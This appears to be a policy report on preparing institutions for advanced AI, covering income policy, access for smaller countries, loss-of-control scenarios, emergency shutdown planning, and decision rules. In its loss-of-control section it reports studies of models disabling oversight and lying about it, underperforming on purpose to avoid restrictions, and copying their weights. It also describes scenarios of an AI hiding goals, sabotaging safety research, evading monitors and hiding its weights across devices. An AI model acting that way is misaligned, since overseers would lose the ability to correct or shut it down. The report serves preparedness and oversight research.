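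This example shows why moving taxes from wages to profits would help less in Britain than in the country where the suppliers are based. A tax on the use of AI, collected where the customer is, would capture more of the money. It would also make AI more expensive for British businesses, and the United States might retaliate against a country that depended on its technology. Another option is a public fund that buys shares in AI companies, including foreign ones, and pays every resident a dividend. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Such a fund would have to invest before AI profits arrived, and it would lose money if they never did.

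Such measures would be necessary by about 2030 in the Transformation Economy scenario, but perhaps not until much later in Augmented Growth. The tax office could therefore prepare the rules and payment systems now and set the amounts as wages change.

A regular payment replaces income but not bargaining power. Nurses and train drivers can strike because other people need their work, but people who live on a state payment have nothing comparable to withhold. Shares in each citizen's name would be harder for a government to take away than a benefit set in an annual budget, and a constitutional right to the payment would be harder still. Neither would bind the owner of the only superintelligence, so in a world like Hyperpower, income reforms would depend on the checks that keep one faction from owning it.

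### Access for countries without a frontier developer

Most countries will buy advanced AI from someone else. In Transformation Economy, access to the best systems sometimes depends on political alignment, and Britain has to rent much of its computing power from the rest of Europe. The Government Office for Science adds that the United States could later nationalise its leading companies and restrict access further.

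A buyer can partly protect itself by signing contracts that require long notice before a supplier withdraws a service, and by keeping an open-weight model ready as a substitute. In this scenario, the leading systems can do most remote work from 2029 and open-weight systems are about 18 months behind, so from about mid-2030 a country that lost access could still run an AI that capable. It would need its own chips and electricity, which Britain lacks in the scenario. For many countries, spare computing capacity may be a better investment than a national model meant to match the American ones.

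The substitute would be much less useful for defence, where being 18 months behind could be decisive. Countries without a frontier developer have more influence when they negotiate as a group, especially if they control something the AI powers need, such as chip-making equipment or energy. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that these countries begin drafting international agreements, which the United States and China could join later.

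### What exists in late 2026

| Need | Already in place | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on those who run AI | Company boards, courts and legislatures; public testing of models in Britain; voluntary commitments by developers | Routine audits for secret loyalties; a jointly governed international laboratory |
| Peace between AI powers | Spy agencies and cyber units; controls on chip exports | AI inspectors; agreed thresholds for sabotage; joint off-switches; a mutual pledge not to attack AI projects |
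| Income without wages | Welfare benefits; taxes on profits, sales and property | A national dividend large enough to replace wages |
| Access for other countries | Commercial contracts, alliances and open-weight models | A guaranteed right to use the best systems |

Many of the institutions in the middle column date from before advanced AI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that current rules could restrain companies and governments tempted to capture a superintelligence. In June 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* was still calling for formal cooperation between AI safety researchers and arms control specialists, an early step towards any treaty. No state has adopted MAIM as a declared doctrine, although Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence and cyber agencies already have the job of spying on rival AI projects and preparing to disrupt them.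 States can therefore already carry out sabotage, but they have not agreed on the limits that are supposed to make it safe.

Britain has gone a little further on employment. Its government has a Future of Work Unit and, as of June 2026, was planning an AI Economics Institute. These bodies can study how AI affects jobs, but they don't replace lost wages.

Governments can set up some of these institutions after the problem they address has appeared. A parliament can raise a tax or a benefit once unemployment has risen, though people would go through a few hard years first. But control over the most capable AI systems has to be divided before those systems exist, because a parliament can't pass a law against an AI-enabled coup after the coup has succeeded.

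## Loss of control: how it could happen and how institutions could prepare

In the third branch, nobody is in charge of the AI, whereas somebody still is after an AI-enabled coup. The definition of this branch follows the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which counts only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report.

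*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) collects several much looser definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers any risk from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, whatever it would take to regain that ability. Safety engineers use a still looser definition, under which control is lost as soon as a system leaves its safe operating limits. A warehouse robot that ignored its stop button for a minute would meet the engineers' definition but fall far short of the loss of control described in this branch.

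### Three conditions that must hold together

For loss of control to occur, Bengio and colleagues say, an AI system would need the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment environment that gave it the opportunity.

The capabilities relevant to loss of control include an AI system's ability to carry out long plans, deceive people, recognise tests, evade monitoring and copy itself. Researchers have seen early forms of most of these in laboratories. In one experiment, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In others, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. One model copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server. But in another set of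 tests, models could not reliably pass cloud computing companies' identity checks, which a system would have to pass to rent servers to run on.

A system would also have to combine these abilities over a long period in the real world. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not do this, partly because agents failed at long tasks. METR later found that one model could handle tasks of 16 hours or more, which weakens that part of their reasoning.

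An AI system might be inclined to undermine control because someone told it to. That person might be malicious, or might have grown attached to the system and want to free it. Misalignment is the more common worry, and it can arise in two ways. Developers may reward something that only resembles what they want. In one experiment, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right without making the answers more accurate. A system may also draw the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

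The deployment environment includes what the system is connected to, how it can reach the outside world, and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot has few opportunities to escape, but the same model with access to cloud computing accounts could start new machines and move its weights to them.

### Why experts disagree

Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Small disagreements about each condition can add up to a very large one. If *C* stands for the capability, *H* for the harmful propensity and *E* for the enabling environment, the chance of losing control is

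P(C) × P(H, given C) × P(E, given C and H)

Suppose a sceptic puts these three conditions at 30%, 10% and 10%, and a more worried colleague puts them at 90%, 60% and 70%. Multiplying the estimates gives 0.3% for the sceptic and about 38% for the colleague. These overall figures differ by a factor of 126, but the estimates for any one condition differ by no more than a factor of seven. The two might make more progress by discussing a single condition, such as whether companies would give such a system access to its own servers, than by arguing about the overall figure.

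The three factors also tend to rise together. More capable AI is more useful, so people have more reason to give it permissions. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit mistakes in the feedback that developers use to train them. Sceptics who rely on today's limited permissions should explain why companies would keep those limits once a less cautious competitor was earning more.

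### Where an incident ends and a loss begins

An agent in a data centre could write malware that exploits previously unknown software flaws and spread it around the world. If the developer noticed, shut the agent down and moved its tests to a more secure site, the damage might be serious, but people would be back in control within days. Shutting the agent down would achieve very little if it had first copied itself to thousands of computers without their owners' knowledge.

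*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases a classification on this difference. Governments need a response plan for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly. Where it would be impossible, such a plan is useless, and governments can only make the situation less likely beforehand. The recoverable cases are either *adversarial*, in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it, or *accidental*, in which many systems interact too fast for people to follow or society comes to depend on AI too heavily to switch it off. The measures fall into three classes of severity.

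| Class | Scale of the measures | Against an AI that resists | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, compulsory human checks |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Cutting networks, denying it computing power | Emergency shutdown orders, splitting up national networks |
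| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Turning off power and production, despite catastrophic damage | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Class 0 includes cases that a developer can end easily, which are not losses of control under the definition that Gruetzemacher adopts from Bengio and colleagues. They are still worth including because officials can't always tell at the time which class they are facing. An incident can seem to be over until a second copy of the system turns up in another country days later.

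### The sudden path

The UK's Take-Off and the Canadian Rogue ASI scenarios both begin with a system whose goals its developers did not intend. The system hides those goals while people could still stop it, and uses the time to gain power.

In Take-Off, a leaked memo suggests that the leading system tried to copy its weights to an outside server. People miss the warning because each incident looks isolated, each repair appears to work, and the system's reasoning has become too opaque to check. Officials who fear falling behind China have put it in control of critical systems. Its supervisors approve nearly everything it recommends, often without fully understanding it, while it secretly sabotages research that might limit its autonomy. No disaster has happened by 2030, but in the Government Office for Science's outlook to 2040, the system might disrupt infrastructure, misuse its scientific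 abilities or win over powerful people, and in the most extreme case threaten humanity's existence.

British ministers would have few ways to intervene. The US government would get the newest systems first, close allies would get limited access several months later, and the public would get them months after that. By the time British testers saw a system, Americans might already depend on it.

In Rogue ASI, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe cautious companies that never combine superintelligence, general intelligence and autonomy in one system, or that keep their systems carefully contained. Less cautious rivals overtake them. The rogue system needs people at first, so it hires, threatens or persuades them to work for it, and earns trust by developing medicines and giving governments good strategic advice. It sabotages competing projects, or convinces people that those projects are the dangerous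 ones. Once its robot factories can build more robot factories, it no longer needs people, and it destroys or disempowers humanity at the moment it judges best.

The step from intelligence to power is doubtful. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that once such a system can outthink humanity, it is most likely too late to stop it, even while it still depends on human help. They compare people to ants trying to stop a corporation from building a power plant, but concede that people have tools that ants lack. How long the system depends on people matters a great deal, because factories take time to build and workers tend to talk about what they are doing, which could give others a chance to intervene.

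Secrecy is also difficult to maintain. If each act of sabotage carried an independent 2% risk of exposure, the chance of carrying out 100 without exposure would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. A very capable system might get the risk per act far below 2%, or act rarely. And exposure is not enough in Take-Off, where somebody leaks the memo and the people in charge explain it away.

### The slow path

People could lose control without any AI system rebelling. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI becomes better than human experts in one area after another. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and concentrate on active loss of control.

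A company that requires a manager to approve every purchase loses business to one that lets AI decide in seconds, so it drops the requirement. Its managers then forget how to do the job. AI also produces more and more of what people read and watch. A government that doesn't need people's work or taxes has less reason to listen to them. Each step makes sense for whoever takes it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota add that one country may be unable to hold back alone, because it would fall behind countries that didn't.

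This process begins in the controlled success scenario and becomes loss of control only when people, even acting together, could no longer reverse it without sacrificing more than they could bear. The change may not happen on any particular day, and every individual system might still obey its owner afterward.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that societies would not slide into disempowerment quietly. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes disempowerment worse, but not the kind that slows it down, which is common in history. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Many of the workers threatened by AI are highly skilled, which might make them better at organising. People also act on what they expect, as when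 customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in social life that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause before the technology arrived. Disempowerment would also probably proceed at different speeds in Europe, China and the United States because their institutions are so different.

The criticism makes a smooth decline less plausible, but a decline interrupted by backlashes can end in the same place, though much later. Suppose the share of important decisions that people make falls by 8% a year. After 20 years, it would be 19% of its starting level. If a backlash every five years instead restored half of what people had lost over that period, the share would fall to about 83% of its previous level every five years, and to 47% of its starting level after 20 years.

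Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Unrest could even speed up the process by giving a frightened government a reason to automate its police. A backlash does more good if it produces something permanent, such as a law that reserves certain decisions for people, and such a law is easier to pass while strikes can still do economic damage.

### When developers' own agents reached real systems

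In 2026, AI developers' agents reached real computer systems, and pauses in training and releases followed. An agent that interferes with a simulation may do so only because the simulation is crude, so these incidents add to the laboratory evidence.

The incidents are most relevant to the deployment environment. An agent can affect outsiders while its developer is still training or testing it, but governments tend to think deployment begins when a company sells a product. A law that applied only to products on sale would not cover training and testing. The incidents also show that agents can do at least some of the things on the capability list outside a laboratory.

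Such incidents are weaker evidence about propensity. An agent may enter a system it should have left alone because that was a shortcut to finishing its task, or because its instructions didn't clearly forbid it. That behaviour is misaligned in the sense that nobody wanted it, but it is very different from having a lasting goal of escaping human control. Investigators would need to see whether the agent did the same thing when it didn't help with its task, and whether it tried to keep running when people shut it down.

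None of the incidents belongs in the loss of control branch, since people could still stop the agents without unacceptable losses. This is partly reassuring, but the public record contains only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, so it can't show how often an agent has gone unnoticed.

The pauses are some evidence against the most pessimistic assumption in Take-Off, that companies in a race always dismiss warnings. But a pause works only while the system is still on machines the developer controls. A company that pauses voluntarily can also resume whenever it chooses, and its competitors can keep going. An if-then commitment, made before anyone knows who will have to stop, would leave companies less room to change their minds.

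### Prevention before training

Before training a model, a developer can't test it but can decide how large and autonomous it will be, which tools it will have, and how securely to isolate the machines it runs on. The developer can also study how the previous model behaved. Some researchers want to build systems that predict and explain but don't pursue goals, and then use them to monitor less trustworthy agents. Others work on *safety cases*, structured arguments that a model is unlikely to defeat its controls.

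Most of these decisions belong to companies. Twelve of them published or updated documents in 2025 explaining how they would manage the risks of more capable models, and most such efforts remain voluntary. The European Union has gone further than most governments. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its code of practice explains how they can do so for loss of control.

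Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend a worldwide halt on superintelligence. This would need a binding agreement that included at least the leading AI powers, and no international body has the authority to enforce one today. It would also need a threshold, but Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to tell when a model is likely enough to undermine control to justify compulsory measures. A regulator could start with a cruder rule, such as requiring a licence for any training run above a certain size or for any agent that will do AI research unsupervised. Such a rule would catch some harmless projects, and developers would eventually find ways to build dangerous systems below the limit.

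### Detection

A developer's staff will usually have the first chance to notice a problem, because they can see the logs and often the model's written reasoning. But if the developer penalises the model for bad behaviour that monitors find, the model may learn to produce reasoning that evades the monitors while the behaviour continues. Models also increasingly recognise tests, so good results may show only how a model acts when it can tell it is being watched.

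Barrett and colleagues adapt a method from industries such as aviation to find failures in the connections between parts of a system. The analyst draws a diagram of who gives instructions, what carries them out and what reports back, and then asks how each connection could fail. For example, a bank's payment agents may have excellent human supervisors who receive a report only once an hour. The supervisors could then learn of a problem up to an hour late, even though every part works as designed. The method can't detect whether a model has hidden goals, and Barrett and colleagues leave open whether it would work for AGI.

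Two separate monitoring teams could also estimate how much they are missing. Suppose one finds 10 incidents and the other finds 8, with 4 on both lists. If the teams work independently and every incident is equally easy to find, the estimated total is

10 × 8 / 4 = 20

The teams have found 14 different incidents, so about six have escaped both. A system that hides well would escape both teams more often than the formula assumes, so the true number could be higher. Even so, a company with only one team can't make this estimate.

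Once a system has left its developer's machines, cloud companies, internet providers and national cyber agencies are more likely to see it, but few of them know what to look for. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, but they can report only what they notice. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend legal protection for staff who disclose dangerous systems. The memo in Take-Off suggests that governments also need someone with the technical skill to judge a disclosure and enough independence to say that the race should wait. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework entirely. This is a serious gap because officials need to know where the system is to choose between cutting off one data centre and cutting off a country.

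### Emergency response

Several groups have begun to plan for this stage. According to Gruetzemacher, Somani and colleagues at RAND proposed a framework in 2025 that stresses how ready organisations are and how well they coordinate, while another RAND team set out which institutions a government needs before it can respond. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a more specific playbook the same year. These plans use broader definitions of loss of control than Gruetzemacher does. One advantage of the broader definitions is that staff who follow a plan during small incidents get practice for a large one.

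Gruetzemacher proposes that containment target what an AI system needs to keep operating: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. *Circuit breakers* would respond automatically to accidents. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. A circuit breaker for AI should disconnect the system if the breaker fails. Circuit breakers would do little against gradual disempowerment, which Gruetzemacher also counts as an accident, because no sensor is triggered when, for example, a tax office loses the last employee who could work without AI.

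Officials would respond to a system that resists with deliberate, increasingly severe steps, keeping each in place until they were confident it had worked. Speed matters most soon after a capable system has escaped and before it has spread, when closing a few data centres might still be enough.

The decision to go further involves a gamble. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *q* the chance that a shutdown would work, *L* the harm that a successful shutdown would prevent, and *D* the harm that the shutdown itself would do. Shutting down is worthwhile if

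p × q × L > D, or p > D / (q × L)

If *L* is 100 times *D* and the shutdown would work half the time, officials should order it once the alarm has more than a 2% chance of being real. At that threshold, nearly all of their shutdowns could be false alarms, and few politicians would keep their jobs after a second false alarm. Halving *D*, for example by giving hospitals their own power and a way to work offline, would halve the threshold to 1% and make a mistaken shutdown easier to forgive.

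Gruetzemacher suggests moving to a harsher class of measures once the damage exceeds roughly the harm those measures would cause. That would be too late for a system that copies itself, because it may have done no damage in the first hour after it escapes, when it is easiest to stop. Officials should therefore act on the damage they expect.

A developer can shut down its own servers, and a cyber agency can advise a network operator, but closing other companies' data centres needs legal authority. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations, which lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. Parliament wrote the Act with other disasters in mind, and if an AI system showed no activity for two months, ministers might let the regulations lapse while it could still be a threat. Ministers would do better to draft the regulations now, decide who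 can trigger them outside working hours, and rehearse with the companies that would have to obey them.

They would still have no power over a data centre in Virginia. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that containing a system spread across borders would require either cooperation or violating other countries' sovereignty, but doesn't develop the point. If the British government asked the American government to close a large data centre, the Americans would want proof, and the British might not be able to give it without revealing how they knew. The two governments could agree beforehand on what evidence would be enough. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend joint emergency plans that would, as a last resort, shut down the internet and all computing equipment that might be infected. Vermeer, also at RAND, has examined a global network shutdown and considers a complete one particularly difficult.

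Containment restricts a rogue AI system but doesn't remove it, so restoring the networks while it remains would bring back the original danger. An adversarial system could divide its weights among thousands of home devices and leave a small program to monitor the news and reassemble it once the emergency was reported over. Vermeer suggests building an AI to hunt the rogue one, but the hunter might need as much freedom as its target, which would give people a second system to worry about. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would be much safer, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would pay for that unless the disaster had already come close to threatening humanity's survival.

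### Recovery

A Class 1 or Class 2 response might itself cause much of the damage. Shops rely on digital systems to order food, pharmacies to order medicines and banks to make payments. If the power is off as well, people who depend on medical equipment at home could die within hours. Energy and health ministries, local authorities, central banks and private utilities would all have to act, mostly under laws they already use for storms and floods, but those laws are based on the assumption that help can arrive from somewhere else.

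Officials also need to plan the order in which they restore services. If they have cut the electricity to stop an AI system, they may need to disconnect the networks before restoring power, or the system could start spreading again as soon as the machines restarted. Gruetzemacher suggests that data centres should restart in a safe mode, with limited functions, until engineers have checked them. A country would also need paper records, radios and people who know how to run a water system by hand.

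According to Gruetzemacher, researchers have worked out how to feed people after a catastrophe, but no government has acted on their findings. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security is responsible for preparing society, but the public can't tell whether its plans would cope with a nationwide loss of infrastructure. A government that ruled by decree while the networks were off might find reasons to keep doing so afterwards, so emergency laws should say when elections and courts must resume.

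### When recovery is impossible

All of this assumes that someone can still give orders and that others can carry them out. By the end of the Rogue ASI scenario, no such people remain. In a less violent version, people might be alive and comfortable, but the AI would control the factories, the power stations and the police, so nobody could carry out a plan to restore human government. For this scenario, Cass-Beggs and da Mota propose stockpiles, citizen defence brigades and non-digital backups. These could help only if people caught the system early, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota themselves say that a mature one can't be stopped.

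A made-up example shows how this affects the value of each kind of preparation. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a recoverable loss that does 10 units of harm and a 1% chance of an irreversible one that does 1,000. The expected harm is 0.4 + 10 = 10.4 units. A recovery plan that halved the harm of recoverable losses would reduce expected harm by 0.2 units. Prevention that made both kinds of loss a tenth less likely would reduce it by 1.04. Measures that turned a tenth of the irreversible losses into recoverable ones would reduce it by 0.001 × 990 = 0.99, nearly as much as prevention. Someone who put the chance of an irreversible loss at zero would find the recovery plan the best of the three.

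The most original part of Gruetzemacher's paper is its set of measures for making otherwise irreversible losses recoverable. Robots would have hardware that stops them unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from equipment under human control. Power stations would keep a physical off-switch that no cyberattack could bypass, and restarting them would take two people. The idea comes from RAND researchers who argue that even a superintelligent system can't break physical and mathematical limits. A system that couldn't forge a code might still persuade or bribe the person who issues it, but the attempt could fail or expose the system.

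Gruetzemacher also hopes that such defences would deter an AI system from trying to take over, because it would be less sure of succeeding. But Gruetzemacher warns in the same paper that a system may take large risks if it expects its developers to replace it soon. Such a system has little to lose, so deterrence would be weakest just before an upgrade.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that prevention is far safer than trying to stop a rogue system, because one that had just gone rogue might avoid detection and weaken people's resolve until it was too strong to stop. People have made aircraft and reactors safer by investigating each accident and changing the design. Prevention here can't rely on that method, because the accident that would teach the most might leave nobody able to apply the lesson. Governments would have to learn from small incidents instead, which gives them a reason to require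 companies to report even those that did no harm.

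## Choosing measures when the branch is unknown

A government has one budget for all three branches, so money it spends on wage supplements can't also pay for shutdown rehearsals. It can't wait to see which branch occurs, because some measures take years to prepare. It could choose the measure with the best average result, choose the one that would be least regrettable if it proved wrong, or start with one policy and switch when an agreed sign appears.

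These rules can lead to different choices even when everyone agrees on the facts. The invented numbers below show how well a country would do under three policies for AI in critical public services. Zero means the country is no better or worse off than today.

| Policy | Stagnation | Controlled success | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: services adopt AI as quickly as they can | 60 | 100 | −200 |
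| Careful: services test AI first and keep a manual fallback | 40 | 70 | −100 |
| Restrictive: services may not use the most capable AI | 0 | 10 | −20 |

### Expected value

In predict-then-act, officials choose the policy with the highest expected value, which is the sum of its payoffs, each weighted by the probability of its branch. Suppose they put the probability of stagnation at 30%, controlled success at 60% and loss of control at 10%. The fast policy then scores 0.3 × 60 + 0.6 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 58, the careful policy 44 and the restrictive policy 4, so they choose the fast policy.

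That choice depends heavily on the 10% probability given to loss of control. If stagnation stays half as likely as controlled success, the careful policy is best when the probability of loss of control is between about 21% and 40%, and the restrictive policy is best above 40%. Two advisers could accept every number in the table and still recommend different policies because one puts loss of control at 10% and the other at 30%.

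The calculation also assumes that the policy doesn't affect which branch occurs. If it does, each policy needs its own probabilities. For example, if the careful policy cut the chance of losing control from 10% to 1% and made controlled success more likely by the same amount, it would score 59.3, slightly higher than the fast one.

### Minimax regret

Regret is the difference between the payoff *u* of a policy *a* in a branch *s* and the payoff of the best available policy there:

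R(a, s) = max_b u(b, s) − u(a, s)

The minimax regret rule finds each policy's largest regret and chooses the policy for which that figure is smallest.

| Policy | Stagnation | Controlled success | Loss of control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| Careful | 20 | 30 | 80 | **80** |
| Restrictive | 60 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

This rule picks the careful policy. It needs no probabilities, which is attractive when nobody can agree on them, but it treats a one-in-a-million branch the same as a likely one. Whoever writes the list of scenarios therefore strongly influences the result.

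Adding an option that nobody intends to choose can also change the answer. Suppose an official proposes spending the whole budget on bunkers, which would score −50 in the first two branches and 0 under loss of control. The careful policy's largest regret would rise to 100, while the restrictive policy's would stay at 90, so the minister would switch from careful to restrictive. The rule also does not account for a measure making a bad branch less likely, because regret compares policies within one branch.

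### Acting on a trigger

The government could instead start with the fast policy and switch to the restrictive one if a warning sign appears. Let *q(s)* be the chance that the sign appears in time in branch *s*, and *w(s)* the payoff from switching partway through. The average result in that branch is

V(s) = q(s) · w(s) + (1 − q(s)) · u(fast, s)

Suppose switching partway gives 30 in stagnation, 50 in controlled success and −50 under loss of control. If the sign appears in time in 70% of loss-of-control cases and falsely in 10% of other cases, switching only when it appears gives averages of 57, 95 and −95. With the same probabilities as before, the expected value is 64.6, higher than that of any fixed policy.

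Expected value favours the fast policy among the three fixed ones, minimax regret favours the careful one, and the trigger policy starts fast but may end up restrictive. The trigger's advantage depends on the quality of the warning. If the chance of a timely warning fell below 26%, the government would do better to adopt AI quickly and ignore the warning sign, because false alarms would lose more than the rare useful warning saved. If the warning never came, the country would suffer the full −200.

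### A stress test of incident reporting

Policymakers rarely have a payoff table for a real policy. The Government Office for Science suggests working through six steps for each scenario, which it calls ask, plan, test, consider, discuss and identify. These steps can be applied to the European Union's requirement that developers of the most capable models report serious incidents. The Office has not published a test of this rule, so the results below are inferences from its scenarios.

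Analysts can ask how the policy would meet its objective and what it would make easier or harder. Here the objective is for officials to hear about dangerous failures early enough to prevent worse ones.

| Scenario | What helps | Where the rule struggles |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI has limited access, so many failures are small, such as deleted emails | Investors have cut back, leaving less money for safety research |
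| Open Frontier | Outsiders can examine open models | Developers can't see what happens on users' machines, and Western rules carry little weight with Chinese suppliers |
| Augmented Growth | Allies share safety standards | It is hard to confirm that countries comply |
| Transformation Economy | Two companies supply most users | Countries that depend on them have little bargaining power |
| Take-Off | One American partnership controls the leading systems | The AI hides its misalignment, and incidents look isolated |

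Officials could plan how to tell which scenario is approaching. For example, they could track the share of reported incidents that involve open-weight models, since a rising share would suggest the Open Frontier scenario.

Officials should check in each scenario whether the policy still works, who gains and loses, and which repairs are needed in more than one scenario. Asking the same questions each time makes the scenarios easier to compare. The UK health department looked at the health system, social care, patients, staff and equity in every scenario it used. In both Open Frontier and Take-Off, the developer may not know what has happened, so officials could also require reports from cloud companies and large customers, and have one office compare them. The European Union could do this by itself, but getting American or Chinese reports would take diplomacy.

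Policymakers can consider which scenario would be best for the objective and how the policy could help bring it about. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents lead to better safety techniques and more cooperation, and good reporting might let governments learn the same lessons from smaller incidents. Policymakers can also discuss how people elsewhere would see the policy. A Chinese developer, for example, might suspect that Europe wanted its commercial secrets.

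Assessing a proposal includes checking whether it would make some scenarios more likely. For example, if companies feared bad publicity, they might stop looking for failures, which would make something like Take-Off more likely. Keeping prompt reports confidential would reduce the incentive to stop looking.

The Office also recommends testing plans against shocks, including the failure of a policy that everyone expected to work. In one of its examples, safety checks agreed by governments and developers fail because nobody can evaluate a general system in all its uses. Incident reporting would then become more valuable, because more failures would first appear while systems were in use.

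### Measures that help in most branches

Cyber defence is useful in every branch. In a stall, it protects companies from criminals whose AI is as good as anyone's. In controlled success, it protects payment systems, which in Transformation Economy have adopted AI so quickly that a cyberattack could do much more damage. An AI system trying to escape would also find fewer computers to break into. But defenders who rely on AI have to give it access to the networks they protect, so they should also use measures that don't need AI, such as separating networks and removing old software.

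Technical experts in government are similarly useful. During a stall they can tell a hospital whether a supplier's claims are true, and in controlled success they can help a legislature check what the executive is doing with AI. If people are losing control, the experts can judge whether a leaked warning is serious. They need time to learn how the systems work, so hiring them after an emergency starts would achieve little.

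Incident reporting has the weaknesses the stress test found, but even an incomplete set of reports can reveal a pattern that no single company sees.

Each of these measures costs money, so one that helps a little in every branch can still be a poor use of the next £10 million if another would prevent a disaster in one branch. Robust measures are a good place to start when officials can't agree on probabilities, but officials still have to decide what to do about measures that help in one branch and harm in another.

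### Three measures that conflict

| Measure | Stagnation | Controlled success | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release of model weights | Makes AI cheap and widely available, but helps attackers | Reduces dependence on a few suppliers, but increases misuse | Harmful, because nobody can recall the copies |
| Rapid adoption in critical services | Mostly helpful, if the tools are reliable | Improves services, but increases job losses and erodes skills | Very harmful, because it gives AI control of essential systems |
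| Restrictions on frontier training | Little benefit, and may delay the next breakthrough | Delays medical and economic gains | Very helpful, if they bind all the leading developers |

In Open Frontier, open weights make countries like Britain less dependent on the United States and let outside researchers examine the models more thoroughly, but attackers benefit too. In Take-Off, the notable developers have stopped releasing weights to limit misuse and protect their lead.

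A trigger can't help once the weights are public, because the government can't reverse the release. A developer that waits a year loses a year of benefits, but it can still publish afterwards. This is a reason to delay releasing a model whose dangers are uncertain, though not to ban every open model. The reason is weaker when a competitor has already published an equally capable model.

Rapid adoption is easier to reverse, at least while staff still remember how to do the work. A health service could therefore adopt AI quickly for appointment letters and more slowly for systems that control oxygen supplies. Adoption also creates political problems that are hard to include in a payoff table. In Transformation Economy, there are large protests and AI is the decisive political issue.

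Restrictions on training work best when they slow everyone who might build a dangerous system. If only one country restricts training, developers may move to another, and licensing could favour a few large companies that can afford lawyers. If AI stalled anyway for technical reasons, the restrictions would prevent little harm and make the stall harder to overcome. Most governments can't restrict the largest training runs alone, because those runs take place in other countries.

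### Choosing signposts

A good signpost changes early, is hard to fake and looks different in different branches. The performance gap between open and closed models partly meets this standard. The gap was recently about three months, and it grows to 18 months in Transformation Economy but narrows in Open Frontier, so a growing gap would count against Open Frontier. But it also grows in Take-Off, so officials couldn't use it to judge whether people would keep control.

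An agency could track human control by recording how often its staff reject an AI system's recommendations. The rate falls in Transformation Economy and is close to zero in Take-Off. But a falling rate may also mean that the recommendations have improved. To help distinguish better recommendations from weaker oversight, the agency could occasionally insert a wrong recommendation and check whether anyone notices. If the share of planted errors that staff caught fell from 80% to 20%, human approval would no longer be much of a safeguard, however good the AI was.

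### If-then commitments and late triggers

An if-then commitment ties a promised action to a signpost. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, described the idea in a report that commenters quote under the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delaying its work if necessary to do so. People can agree on such a commitment even if they disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive.

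The developer needs time to notice the capability, confirm it and act. Suppose the next test is three months away, a proper study takes six months and building the safeguards takes another three. If the relevant ability doubles every *d* months and the total delay is *t* months, the trigger has to be at

danger level / 2^(t/d)

With a 12-month delay and a doubling time of four months, the developer should start acting at an eighth of the dangerous level. With a doubling time of seven months, it could wait until about 30% of that level. A low threshold gives more time but causes more false alarms, and a company that has delayed a product three times for nothing will be tempted to raise the threshold.

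Anthropic has had this difficulty with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original 2023 version included a sixfold safety buffer in its testing method. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that the company replaced the buffer in 2024 with more general requirements, because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. The same update raised the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left too little time for thorough testing. Both changes may have improved the tests, but the longer interval could delay the discovery of a dangerous capability.

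### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy was probably the best-known if-then commitment in AI. It required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. According to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this implicitly required the company to pause training if its safeguards couldn't keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company removed this pledge on 24 February 2026.

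Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused developer could no longer do useful safety research. According to Futurism, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

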